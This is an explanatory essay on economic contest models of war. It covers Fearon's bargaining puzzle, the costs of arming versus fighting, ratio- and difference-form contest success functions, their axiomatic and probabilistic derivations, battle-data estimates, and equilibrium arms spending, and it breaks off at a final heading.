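# Does the cost of fighting keep rational parties at peace? Contest models of conflict and their limits

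## The question, and the costs that must be told apart

Economists and political scientists use contest models to study disputes in which each side spends resources to improve its chance of winning something valuable, such as territory, a market, a government licence or a court verdict. Every such model is built around a contest success function, a formula that gives each party's chance of winning based on what all the parties spend. The parties play a game in which they choose how much to spend and, in many versions, whether to attack and whether to settle. The modeller then works out what each party would do if it consistently pursued its own gain.

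These models bear on the old puzzle of why people fight even though both sides lose something by it. A small example shows why two rational parties may not keep the peace even when both lose by fighting.

### Why a costly fight can still happen

Two parties dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 20 whoever wins. The political scientist Fearon uses the same figures in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The expected value of fighting is the sum of what a party gets in each outcome times the probability of that outcome, minus the cost: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30. The winner of any one fight ends up 80 ahead and the loser 20 behind, and 30 is the average over many such fights. In general, a party that wins a prize worth V with probability p and loses c by fighting can expect pV − c.

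A risk-neutral party cares only about that average, so it would give up the fight for any sure payment above 30 and refuse any payment below it. A risk-averse party dislikes the gamble and would take somewhat less than 30 to escape it, while a risk-loving party would hold out for more. Most contest models make both parties risk-neutral, partly because it keeps the arithmetic simple. Risk neutrality also makes a 60 per cent chance of the whole prize worth the same as a certain 60 per cent share. One formula can therefore describe either a winner-take-all fight or a division of the prize, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) point out in their survey, *Economics of Conflict*.

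Leaders are probably risk-averse about war, which should make them more willing to settle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas are less sure of this when several things are uncertain at once, and in 2007 they knew of no formal study of that case. Fearon likens risk-loving leaders to compulsive gamblers, who accept one bet after another until they can expect to lose the state. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he allows that Hitler may have been.

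Each party expects 30 from a fight, less than the 50 it would get from an even split. But an even split may not be on offer. Suppose the first party holds 20 of the 100, the second holds 80, the winner of a fight takes both holdings, and nobody proposes a different division. The first party attacks because it expects 30 from a fight and would otherwise keep only 20. The second then resists because it also expects 30 from fighting and would keep nothing if it gave in. The fight uses up 40 of the 100, even though each party made the best choice available to it at the time.

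Both parties would have done better with an agreement. If the second party had handed over 20, the holdings would have been 40 and 60, both above 30. Economists call an outcome inefficient if another would leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off. By that standard, any war that costs both sides something is inefficient, because they could have reached the same terms without the losses. Fearon stresses that this holds even for wars that both governments wanted and thought a good bet. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) quotes an earlier statement of the idea by the economists Brito and Intriligator, who observed in 1985 that both parties would usually gain if the expected loser compensated the expected winner and nobody fought. By Baliga and Sjöström's account, Carthage did something similar in 238 BC, when it avoided a war with Rome by giving up Sardinia and 1,200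 talents.

However, a fight can be inefficient and still be unavoidable. To avoid it, the parties must find terms that both accept and that each can rely on afterwards. The party that holds 80 may not believe that its poorer rival would win half the time, and may refuse to hand over 20. Or it may believe this but worry that the 20 will fund another attack next year.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that a settlement needs the agreement of both parties, whereas one party can start a fight by itself. In his lecture notes, also titled *Causes of War*, Branislav Slantchev points out that a party under attack can always capitulate, so in that sense a war requires both parties to choose to fight. The example fits both descriptions, since one party preferred attacking to keeping what it had and the other preferred resisting to giving in. Neither had to prefer war to every possible agreement.

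### Arming is one cost and fighting another

So far the parties' strength has been fixed, but in most contest models they choose it by spending resources. These resources are called arming, or effort. They raise a party's chance of winning, and the party does not get them back even if it wins.

Each party in the dispute over 100 can spend either nothing or 10 on arms. If both make the same choice, they are equally strong and divide the prize evenly. If only one arms, it takes everything, because the other cannot resist. The table shows what the first party ends up with after paying for its arms.

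| | The other spends 0 | The other spends 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **First party spends 0** | 50 | 0 |
| **First party spends 10** | 90 | 40 |

A best reply is the choice that gives a party the most, taking the other party's choice as fixed. The best reply here is always to arm, which yields 90 instead of 50 against an unarmed rival and 40 instead of nothing against an armed one. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each party's choice is a best reply to the other's, so neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. Such a combination is stable, but it can be a poor result for everyone. In this game's only equilibrium, both parties arm and each ends with 40. Both would prefer the 50 they would each get if neither armed, but either could then gain another 40 by arming alone.

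Much of this depends on the assumption that a lone armed party takes everything. Hirshleifer (1989) showed in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that two parties can both remain unarmed in equilibrium if the formula instead leaves an unarmed party some chance of success.

Each party in this example is 10 poorer before any fighting starts. If the two now settle on an even split, each keeps 40. If they fight, each loses a further 20 and can expect 50 − 10 − 20 = 20. The fall from 50 to 40 is the cost of arming, which a party bears in both war and armed peace. The fall from 40 to 20 is the cost of open fighting, which it bears only if a fight breaks out. Modellers write the cost of open fighting either as a fixed loss (c) to each party or as a fraction (d) of the prize that the fight destroys. Garfinkel and Skaperdas separate the two costs by dividing the game into two stages. The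 parties first choose their arms, and then either agree on a division, in a "cold" war, or fight a "hot" one.

The distinction matters because the two costs affect different decisions. When the parties consider whether to fight, only the 20 counts, because the 10 is spent either way. When they consider how much to arm, the effect of war's likely damage depends on whether they expect to fight, at least in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's benchmark model, where war destroys a fraction of everything the parties produce. Parties who expect to fight buy the same quantity of arms whatever that fraction is, because destruction reduces the extra output that one more weapon would win and the output given up to make it in the same proportion. Parties who expect to settle, and to share equally what they save by not fighting, arm less as war becomes more destructive. A high cost of fighting can therefore be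 very effective at preventing war and still leave the parties as heavily armed as before.

Peace has costs too. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), the waste comes from deterrence, because the arms a state buys to discourage an attack make the status quo less valuable to it. A party that must spend 10 every year to guard its half of the prize has less to lose from war than one that spends nothing. A war that removed the rival for good would also end this yearly spending, a possibility that Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyze in a two-period model.

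### Five questions in place of one

The question of whether the cost of fighting keeps rational parties at peace combines several questions, which can have different answers in the same dispute.

1. Does cost reduce arming to zero? In the table it did not, although both parties would have been better off without arms.
2. Does cost make an attack worse than keeping what one has? It did for the party that held 80, which would have exchanged a sure 80 for an expected 30. It did not for the party that held 20.
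3. Is there a settlement that both parties prefer to fighting? In the example there was, since holdings of 40 and 60 beat 30 for each.
4. Will the parties find it? Each may know things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has something to gain by exaggerating.
5. Will they keep it? A party that grows stronger after signing may do better by breaking the agreement.

### Where the models come from, and what they leave out

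In a 1954 book, the economist Trygve Haavelmo formally modeled the choice between producing goods and grabbing them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas believe he was the first economist to do so, and add that this work, unlike his econometrics, had no discernible impact. According to the University of Oslo's page *Main research areas*, the book was meant to explain economic disparities between regions of the world, and it anticipated later research on rent-seeking, the use of resources to capture a gain, such as a monopoly, instead of producing one. Contest models took hold in the study of rent-seeking after Gordon Tullock published a game in 1980 in which each player invests effort to win a prize. From 1988, Jack Hirshleifer applied the approach to conflict in general. He counted military combat, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and even sibling rivalry as contests, and he built models in which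 the parties must also produce whatever they fight over. Fearon's 1995 article on bargaining came out of international relations, where scholars had long given reasons why a leader might find war attractive. Fearon asked why two leaders would fail to reach a deal that both preferred to war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-stage game draws on both traditions, since its parties arm as they would in a contest and then bargain under the threat of war.

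The models mostly treat each party as a single decision-maker who enjoys all the gains of a fight and bears all its costs. This simplification limits what one can conclude from them, because leaders may collect the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Such leaders could rationally choose a war whose harm to their country outweighs the benefits. Fearon thinks mechanisms like this are very important in practice, but sets them aside because he wants to know whether war could occur without them.

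The basic models also assume that the parties know each other's aims: each wants more of the prize, and neither enjoys fighting for its own sake. Modellers add private information later, as a deliberate complication. In their survey, Baliga and Sjöström assume two unitary actors, a resource that the parties can divide as finely as they like, no misperceptions, and a war that ends the game with one winner. Other researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions. When pride or ideology makes any compromise unacceptable, fighting is no longer inefficient in the economist's sense, and Baliga and Sjöström's survey excludes such cases.

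Finally, no authority above the parties can hold them to a promise. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, a term that here does not imply chaos. Under anarchy, a contract binds the parties only as far as they can enforce it themselves, ultimately by threatening force. The assumption suits states better than litigants or striking workers, who can usually get a court to enforce a signed settlement. Even between states, anarchy alone does not explain war. It means that nothing stops a party from using force, and Fearon complains that the older literature often went no further. A party that would lose by fighting still needs a reason to prefer the fight to a deal, so an explanation of war has to show how the lack of an enforcer prevents a particular deal.

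## Choosing a formula for who wins

Each party's even chance of winning in the dispute over 100 was an assumption. A contest success function replaces that assumption with a formula. Economists compare it to a production function, which gives a factory's output from its labour and machines. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) point out that a contest success function differs in giving probabilities of winning and losing instead of a definite output.

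Most of these functions share one structure, the additive form. Let G₁ and G₂ stand for the two parties' efforts, and let f be a function that converts effort into fighting strength. It is never negative, and it rises with effort. Party 1's chance of winning is then

p₁ = f(G₁) / (f(G₁) + f(G₂)).

The formula works like a raffle in which f(G) is the number of tickets a party holds. With more than two parties, the denominator is the sum of all the parties' strengths.

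If neither party has any strength, the fraction becomes zero divided by zero, and modellers usually assume that each party has an even chance of winning. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* question this assumption, since even odds may poorly describe a dispute in which nobody makes an effort.

### Ratios and differences

The modeller still has to choose f. Setting f(G) = G^m gives the ratio form, which Tullock used in his rent-seeking game:

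p₁ = G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m).

Setting f(G) = exp(kG), where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, gives the difference form:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(G₂ − G₁))).

The positive numbers m and k determine how much an advantage counts. In the table below, m is 1 and k is about 0.139, which makes the two forms agree when one party spends 10 and the other 5. The last two columns give the bigger spender's chance of winning.

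| Efforts | Lead | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 5 | 5, or twice as much | 67% | 67% |
| 100 against 95 | 5, or about 5% more | 51% | 67% |
| 100 against 50 | 50, or twice as much | 67% | 99.9% |
| 5 against 0 | 5, against an unarmed rival | 100% | 67% |

Under the difference form, a lead of 5 gives the same chance of winning whether the armies are small or large. Under the ratio form, the chance depends on how many times larger one army is than the other, so a lead of 5 over a rival with 95 gives almost no advantage.

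Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, compares the two forms by asking which larger battle gives the same chances of winning as two fighters against one. The difference form implies 1,001 against 1,000, while the ratio form implies 2,000 against 1,000. One extra fighter should matter less in a large battle, which counts against the difference form. But a large army may also be able to exploit a two-to-one advantage better than a pair of fighters can, and the ratio form doesn't allow for that.

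### How decisive an advantage is

The exponent m, or decisiveness, is easiest to understand through the odds. Dividing party 1's chance by party 2's gives

p₁ / p₂ = (G₁ / G₂)^m.

A party that spends twice as much as its rival has odds of winning of two to one when m is 1, four to one when m is 2, and about 1.4 to one when m is 0.5. The table gives the stronger party's chance of winning for several values of m.

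| m | 10 against 5 | 100 against 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 62.5% |
| Increasing without limit | 100% | 100% |

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe m as a measure of noise. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort does not affect the odds. As m grows without limit, it becomes an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. Many models start from this winner-take-all rule. It is standard in Colonel Blotto games, where each player divides a limited budget among several contests at once. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, treat it as one contest success function among many.

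Hirshleifer places Frederick Lanchester's military model at the same extreme. During the First World War, Lanchester wrote equations for the rates at which two armies destroy each other, and in them the larger force, adjusted for quality, always wins. Hwang thinks this comparison can mislead. The equations approximate a random process well only when the armies are large and unevenly matched, so luck can still decide a close fight.

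Decisiveness also affects when extra effort most improves a party's chance of winning. When m is 1 or less, each additional unit of effort raises that chance by less than the one before. When m is above 1, each unit adds more than the last up to a turning point, and less after it. If m is 2, Hirshleifer's formula puts the turning point where a party has about 58 per cent of its rival's effort and a 25 per cent chance of winning. The difference form always puts it at equal efforts. Hirshleifer considered this truer to war, where an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. He cited the military historian T. N. Dupuy, whose curves for Allied and German forces in the Second World War generally put the turning point close to equality but not exactly there. Dupuy attributed the gap to the better performance of German units.

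Many modellers keep m at 1 or below because higher values can leave a game without a stable pair of effort choices. This limit is not based on measurements of m in real fights.

### Defenders, head starts and draws

In the formulas so far, parties that spend the same have the same chance. A defender behind walls usually does better than that. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a version with a weight φ between 0 and 1:

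p₁ = φf(G₁) / (φf(G₁) + (1 − φ)f(G₂)).

If party 1 is the defender and φ is 0.6, it wins 60 per cent of the time against an attacker who makes equal effort. To get an even chance, the attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's effort when m is 1, but about 1.22 times when m is 2. The same φ therefore helps the defender less in a more decisive contest. Grossman and Kim used this form in 1995 to separate offence from defence, and Clark and Riis derived its ratio version from axioms in 1998.

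An advantage can also be a fixed amount. In the rule that Paarporn and Marden call "favoritism", one side has a head start measured in units of effort, and the larger total wins. A head start of 5 could settle a contest between efforts of 10 and 12 but would rarely matter between efforts in the thousands, whereas a weight such as φ has the same effect at every scale.

Many battles also end without a winner, leaving both sides in much the same bargaining position as before. Blavatskyy derived a formula that allows for this:

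p₁ = f₁(G₁) / (1 + f₁(G₁) + f₂(G₂)).

The two sides' chances of victory now add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance of a draw. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest thinking of the extra 1 as the strength of a third contestant, Nature, and of a draw as Nature's victory. If strength simply equals effort, a contest of 10 against 5 ends in a draw about 6 per cent of the time, and a contest of 1 against 0.5 ends in a draw 40 per cent of the time. Draws become rare as armies grow because Nature's strength stays at 1.

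A modeller who thinks big armies reach stalemate as often as small ones needs another version. Jia found one by supposing that a fight is a draw unless one side outperforms the other by more than some threshold. Jia and Skaperdas write it as

p₁ = f(G₁) / (f(G₁) + cf(G₂)),

where c here is a number above 1 and not the cost of fighting. With c at 1.5 and strength again equal to effort, 10 against 5 gives the stronger side 57 per cent, the weaker side 25 per cent and a draw 18 per cent, and 1,000 against 500 gives exactly the same.

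### Deriving the formulas from axioms

One way to justify a formula is to list the properties that any reasonable contest should have and show that only this formula has them all. Skaperdas did this in 1996, starting with five axioms that apply to contests with any number of parties. Here S is a group of some of the parties, and pᵢ(S) is party i's chance of winning a contest among that group alone.

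| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Chances are never negative, and they add up to 1. | pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σpᵢ = 1 |
| Monotonicity | More effort raises a party's own chance and lowers its rivals' chances. | pᵢ rises with Gᵢ and falls with Gⱼ |
| Anonymity | Only efforts matter, not who makes them. | Swapping Gᵢ and Gⱼ swaps pᵢ and pⱼ |
| Consistency | Parties in a smaller contest keep the relative chances they had in the full one. | pᵢ(S) = pᵢ / (sum of pⱼ over all j in S) |
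| Independence | The efforts of outsiders do not affect a contest among the others. | pᵢ(S) stays the same when Gₕ changes, for any h outside S |

Together these properties imply the additive form, and one more axiom determines f. If multiplying everyone's effort by the same number t leaves the chances unchanged, so that pᵢ(tG) = pᵢ(G), the result is the ratio form. If adding the same amount C to everyone's effort leaves them unchanged, so that pᵢ(G + C) = pᵢ(G), the result is the difference form. The multiplication axiom is convenient because the chances then do not depend on whether the modeller counts soldiers singly or in thousands. Under the difference form, changing the units requires a new value of k.

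Independence is the most doubtful of the five axioms. Suppose three countries have equal armies, so that each has a one-in-three chance of dominating a region. If the third country doubles its army and m is 1, the other two each fall to one in four and remain level with each other. But if the third country borders only one of them, its new troops should threaten that neighbour more, and the formula does not account for geography or alliances. The formula also makes strength transitive. If A has odds of two to one against B, and B has the same odds against C, then A must have odds of four to one against C. This rules out the possibility that A's archers beat B's infantry, B's infantry beat C's cavalry, and C's cavalry beat A's archers.

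With only two parties there is no outsider, so independence does not restrict the formula. The case for the additive form then rests on wanting a formula that would still work if a third party joined.

Changing the axioms gives other formulas. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, replace independence with an axiom that ties any two parties' chances in a large contest to their chances in a contest between just the two of them. The resulting functions depend on differences in effective effort, but some of them also pass the multiplication test, so a modeller can use differences without making the result depend on the units of effort. *New contest success functions* (2014) derives a family that satisfies a mixture of the multiplication and addition axioms and includes both standard forms as special cases. Axioms can show which assumptions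 a formula depends on, but evidence is needed to tell whether real conflicts satisfy them.

### Deriving the formulas from luck in battle

Another way to justify a formula is to model the fight itself. Each side performs according to its effort, plus or minus some luck, and the side that performs better wins.

Suppose luck is added to effort, so that party i's performance is Gᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random number. Party 1 wins if G₁ + ε₁ is greater than G₂ + ε₂, or equivalently if ε₂ − ε₁ is less than G₁ − G₂, so its chance of winning depends only on the difference between the efforts. If the random numbers follow the extreme-value distribution, which statisticians use for the largest of many random draws, the result is the difference form. The economist Daniel McFadden showed this in 1974 for consumer choices. If luck follows the bell curve instead, the result is the probit, which has a very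 similar shape. Conflict theorists have mostly avoided the probit because it has no simple algebraic expression.

Luck can also multiply effort, as when a commander's blunder wastes half of whatever army he has. Party i's performance is then θᵢGᵢ. In an exercise in their 1992 textbook, Hirshleifer and Riley asked readers to show that this leads to the ratio form with m = 1 if θ follows an exponential distribution. In that case performance is exponential with mean Gᵢ. Party 1's chance comes from taking each possible performance x by party 2 and multiplying its likelihood by the chance that party 1 exceeds x:

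p₁ = ∫ (1/G₂) exp(−x/G₂) exp(−x/G₁) dx = (1/G₂) / (1/G₁ + 1/G₂) = G₁ / (G₁ + G₂),

where x runs from zero to infinity.

Jia later extended the result to any positive m and any number of parties, using noise whose probability of falling below z is exp(−az^(−m)), where a is positive. A higher m makes the noise less spread out, so the outcome depends more on effort. When m is 1 or less, extreme luck is common enough that the noise has no finite average.

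Jia and Skaperdas report a more intuitive interpretation by Fu and Lu, in which more effort produces more independent attempts and only each side's best attempt counts. If one side makes ten attempts and the other five, and each attempt is equally likely to be the best, the first side wins two times out of three. This interpretation fits a research race or a design competition better than a siege.

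The two derivations are closely related because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithm of effort, with m in place of k. As Hwang observes, choosing between the two forms can therefore be seen as choosing how to measure effort.

When a person decides a dispute, luck needs a different explanation. Jia and Skaperdas describe a linear formula, p₁ = α + h₁(G₁) − h₂(G₂), where α is a starting chance and h₁ and h₂ measure how persuasive each side's evidence is. Skaperdas and Vaidya derived it for an audience, such as a judge, that updates its opinion as both sides produce evidence. It is also called the difference form, but it is not the formula in the tables above. *Foundations for Contest Success Functions* (2010) starts from the contestants' uncertainty about what type of administrator is running the contest. This approach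 can justify several well-known functions when there are two contestants, but it runs into difficulties with more than two.

### Matching the formula to the dispute

A modeller can narrow the choice by asking what happens to a party that spends nothing. Under the ratio form, it loses everything to any armed rival. Hirshleifer considered this unrealistic because a victor must use resources to find and carry off the spoils even when nobody resists, so a party that surrenders may keep something. Under the difference form, with k at 0.139 as before, an unarmed party's chance of winning, or share of the prize, is one third against a rival that spends 5, but only about 0.1 per cent against a rival that spends 50. The ratio form can also leave an unarmed party with something if the modeller adds a constant to each party's strength, a variant that Amegashie examined in 2006. If strength equals effort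 plus 1, the unarmed party keeps 14 per cent against the rival that spends 5 and 2 per cent against the rival that spends 50.

Hirshleifer recommends the ratio form for a nearly ideal battle, fought on uniform ground with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He recommends the difference form where the loser has places of refuge, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. These conditions give good reason to think that a beaten party will keep something, but weaker reason to accept the difference form's other implication, that the odds are the same at 100 against 95 as at 10 against 5.

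If surprise gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, the weight φ should favour the attacker. With equal forces and a weight of 0.6 on the attacker's side, each party has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance if the other does. Each party therefore needs two values of p, one for attacking and one for being attacked.

Convenience has probably influenced the literature as much as any of these considerations. Garfinkel and Skaperdas attribute the ratio form's popularity partly to its easy algebra, and note that under the difference form several standard models have no equilibrium in which each party chooses a definite level of effort. But the ratio form rules out an equilibrium in which both parties stay unarmed, so a modeller who chooses it for convenience settles part of the question about peace by assumption.

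### What battle records show

In their 2007 survey, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions, although Rotte and Schmidt had done related work in 2002. They used a large collection of battles, coded by military historians, to find out what makes an attacker win. By their estimates, better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27, better intelligence by 26 and surprise by 14. Superior numbers helped throughout the period studied, but technology had no clear effect. If these figures are roughly right, a formula based only on soldiers or money leaves out much of what decides a battle.

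However, the historians knew who had won when they graded each army's leadership and morale, so they may have graded the winners generously. Reiter and Stam, cited by Jia and Skaperdas, reply that such a bias would have produced very strong correlations between these grades and victory, but few significant correlations appear.

Hwang estimated the contest success functions using 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe for which the number of soldiers on each side is recorded. The ratio form fitted best with m at about 0.70, which means that an army twice the size of an otherwise equal enemy would win about 62 per cent of the time. The ratio form predicted 67.6 per cent of the results correctly and the difference form 65.4 per cent, but these percentages ignore how confident each prediction was. The log-likelihoods that Hwang reports take confidence into account, and they imply that the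 actual results were roughly 300,000 times as probable under the fitted ratio form as under the fitted difference form.

Hwang also built a more general formula with a parameter ρ, which is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. If an army outnumbers its enemy two to one and the enemy adds one soldier, the larger army must add 2^ρ soldiers to keep its chances unchanged, which is one under the difference form and two under the ratio form. Hwang estimated ρ at 1.13 with a standard error of 0.22, which is within one standard error of 1 and more than five from 0. Hwang tentatively favors the ratio form, and the finding applies to one century of European warfare.

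For 188 observations from the Second World War, Hwang found a much higher m, about 3.42. At that value, an army with twice its enemy's strength would win about 91 per cent of the time. Part of the gap may come from how strength was measured, because the older records count soldiers while the newer ones compare "combat power". The higher m therefore does not by itself show that modern war is more decisive. The newer records also give only the ratio between the two sides, so they cannot be used to test the difference form.

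Any estimate of this kind has other problems. Commanders choose how many troops to commit partly by how they expect the battle to go, and they may withdraw once it is lost, so the result affects effort as well as the other way round. Jia and Skaperdas also doubt that ordinary statistical tests can tell similar formulas apart. When Jia compared three formulas on professional basketball results, the probit did better than both the ratio and the difference form. A study of the 1986 National League baseball season found that the probit and the difference form gave nearly the same results.

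Battles also differ from the wars that most conflict models describe, because luck tends to even out over a series of battles. If an army has a 62 per cent chance of winning each battle, and the war goes to the first side to win three, it has about a 72 per cent chance of winning the war. For an army twice the size of its enemy, this corresponds to raising m from 0.70 to about 1.3, above the ceiling of 1 that many of the models assume.

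## Working out how much each side spends on arms

Once a modeller has a formula for who wins, they can work out how much each party would spend on arms. In the simplest game, two parties contest a prize worth V to each of them. They choose their arms at the same time, cannot bargain, and lose nothing in the fight except what they spent on arms. If a unit of arms costs 1, party 1's expected payoff is p₁V − G₁ and party 2's is p₂V − G₂.

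### Equal parties under the ratio form

A party gains by adding arms as long as the last unit brings in more than it costs. Under the ratio form, calculus shows that party 1's chance of winning rises with its own arms at the rate

mp₁p₂ / G₁.

Multiplying this by V gives the value of one more unit, and party 1 stops where that value has fallen to 1, the cost of the unit. It therefore chooses G₁ = mp₁p₂V. The same steps for party 2 give G₂ = mp₁p₂V. The two amounts are equal, so each party has an even chance and p₁p₂ is one quarter. In equilibrium,

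G₁ = G₂ = mV/4.

With a prize of 100 and m at 1, each party spends 25. Each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 50 − 25 = 25, compared with 50 if both had stayed unarmed. Neither can do better by changing only its own spending. Against a rival that spends 25, a party that spent 16 or 36 would expect about 23.

Parties spend more on arms when the contest is more decisive. Each spends 12.5 when m is 0.5 and 50 when m is 2, at which point their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Above 2 the formula no longer describes an equilibrium, because each party would expect a loss and would do better to spend nothing. Hwang's estimate of m for seventeenth-century battles, 0.70, implies that each party spends 17.5. His estimate for the Second World War, 3.42, is far above the limit, so this simple model doesn't predict a fixed level of spending for that war.

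These are the amounts that rational parties would choose, and people in laboratory contests usually spend more.

### Why the parties do not both disarm

Each party would gain 25 from mutual disarmament, but disarmament is not an equilibrium. Under the ratio form, a party that spends any amount against an unarmed rival takes the whole prize. If both are unarmed, either one can therefore raise its result from 50 to 99.99 by spending 0.01.

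An outcome in which only one party arms is not stable either. Against an unarmed rival, the armed party would want to cut its spending to almost nothing, since a tiny amount wins just as surely. But its rival could then beat it cheaply. If party 1 spends only 1 and m is 1, party 2's best reply is 9, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of winning. Party 1's best reply to 9 is 21, party 2's best reply to 21 is about 24.8, and after that both parties spend practically 25.

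Each side stops at 25 because more arms would cost it more than they bring in. Against a rival that spends 100 or more, a party does best to spend nothing. Arming was always the best reply in the earlier table, but that table allowed only two levels of arms.

### Dearer weapons and bigger prizes

Suppose a unit of arms costs w instead of 1. Each party buys arms until one more unit is worth w to it, so it buys mV/(4w) units and spends mV/4. When the price doubles from 1 to 2, each party in the example buys 12.5 units instead of 25 and still spends 25. The odds depend only on the ratio of the two arsenals, which doesn't change when both shrink by half. A tax that doubled the price of weapons would therefore leave the parties no richer, although a fight with half as many weapons might do less damage.

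Spending rises in proportion to the prize. If the prize grows from 100 to 300, each party's spending grows from 25 to 75. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) apply this in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* to a country where two groups compete for oil-producing land. Each group spends a quarter of the value of the contested oil on guns, so its spending doubles when the world price of oil doubles.

In the basic model, a bigger prize still leaves both parties better off, because they spend only part of the increase on arms. For a range of prices, however, the oil country becomes poorer when the oil price rises, because its people pay more for the oil they consume and up to half of the extra oil income goes into arms. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite research by Dube and Vargas on Colombia, where oil prices rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005 and paramilitary attacks increased by an additional 14 per cent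 in the average oil-producing municipality. This supports the claim that a more valuable prize brings more conflict, but it does not test whether spending rises in proportion, because attacks are not a measure of spending.

### When a prize is too small to arm for

The difference form gives a very different answer. Here party 1's chance of winning rises with its own arms at the rate

kp₁p₂.

Unlike the expression for the ratio form, this one is not divided by G₁, so the first unit of arms is not especially valuable against an unarmed rival. Since p₁p₂ is at most one quarter, a unit of arms is worth at most kV/4. If kV is 4 or less, no unit is worth more than the 1 it costs, so each party does best to stay unarmed whatever the other does.

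Suppose k is 0.02, so that having 10 more units of arms than its rival raises a party's chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent. Peace holds for any prize up to 4/0.02 = 200. With a prize of 100, the first unit of arms adds only 0.5 to a party's expected winnings, less than its cost of 1, so neither party buys it. With a prize of 300, the first unit adds 1.5, and mutual disarmament breaks down. Hirshleifer gave an example at the threshold, with k at 0.04 and a prize of 100, in which both parties stay unarmed and each receives 50.

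The price of arms also matters more than it did under the ratio form. If arms cost w per unit, the threshold becomes 4w/k. When w doubles to 2, the threshold rises to 400, so the parties no longer arm for the prize of 300. Better weapons lower the threshold. If both parties' arms become twice as effective, a prize of 150 gives them as much incentive to arm as a prize of 300 did before, and the peace over it ends. Under the ratio form, an improvement shared by both sides would change nothing.

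This is why Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, concludes that advances in weaponry often cause conflict and only occasionally end it. He illustrates this with cases such as the North American fur trade, which made firearms affordable to Native Americans from the early seventeenth century, but he does not test the model against them. The conclusion also depends on the difference form, which fitted Hwang's seventeenth-century battles worse than the ratio form did.

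### What happens above the threshold

If two parties both value the prize at 300, k is still 0.02 and arms cost 1 per unit, a party's best choice against an unarmed rival is to spend about 66. The rival's best reply is to lead by 66, so it spends about 132, and the first party replies with 198. To lead again, the rival would have to spend 263, which is more than its improved chance of winning is worth. It does better to spend nothing and keep the small chance that the difference form leaves to an unarmed party. The first party then does best to cut back to 66, and the cycle begins again.

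No pair of fixed amounts is stable here, so the equilibrium has to be in mixed strategies. Each party picks its spending at random from several amounts, with probabilities that give its rival no reason to favour any one reply. Ewerhart and Sun (2018) proved in *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest* that equal parties have exactly one equilibrium, which uses a limited number of spending levels, always including zero. In the example, each party spends nothing 45 per cent of the time and about 129 otherwise, so both are unarmed about one time in five. Each spends about 71 on average and expects to be left with 79, compared with 150 if both could disarm.

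When the parties value the prize differently, one of them may spend nothing on arms. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to party 1 and 100 to party 2. Party 1 spends about 66 and wins 93 per cent of the time, for an expected net gain of 307. Party 2 spends nothing and wins 7 per cent of the time, for an expected gain of about 7. Hirshleifer calls this one-sided submission. It cannot happen under the ratio form, because the armed party would always want to cut its spending further.

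Hirshleifer left the mixed strategies unsolved. Ewerhart later showed that each pair of valuations has only one equilibrium, which is always one of four types. The table gives an example of each type with k at 0.02.

| Worth to party 1 | Worth to party 2 | Party 1 spends | Party 2 spends | Ewerhart's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Peace |
| 1,500 | 300 | 167 | 0 | Submission |
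| 1,000 | 300 | 159 | 0 (91% of the time) or 225 (9%) | Insurgency |
| 300 | 300 | 0 (45%) or 129 (55%) | 0 (45%) or 129 (55%) | War |

A prize of 300 is above the threshold, so party 2 would arm against an equal. It submits in the second row only because party 1 values the prize so highly that competing would be too expensive. In the third row, party 1 spends slightly less, and party 2 occasionally surprises it by spending enough to overtake it. If the prize became worth more to party 1, party 2 would do this less often but spend just as much each time. If the prize became worth more to party 2, party 2 would do this more often and spend more each time.

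Ewerhart argues that the parties can approach a mixed equilibrium without choosing their spending at random, which governments and rebels may seem unlikely to do. If they meet repeatedly and each chooses the best reply to its rival's record so far, how often they choose each amount gets closer over time to the equilibrium frequencies.

The insurgency type is less robust because it depends on luck following a smooth curve, as in the standard difference form. If luck is spread evenly over a fixed range, as in a model by Che and Gale, insurgency appears only when the weaker party's valuation takes one exact value. The names of the types can also mislead, because nobody in the model decides to attack. "Peace" means that neither side spends anything on the contest, and "war" means that both sides randomize their spending.

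Luck still discourages arming when there are more than two parties. Ewerhart and Sun found in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that at most one party arms when luck plays a large or moderate part. When luck matters little, some parties choose their spending at random.

### Peace ruled out by assumption

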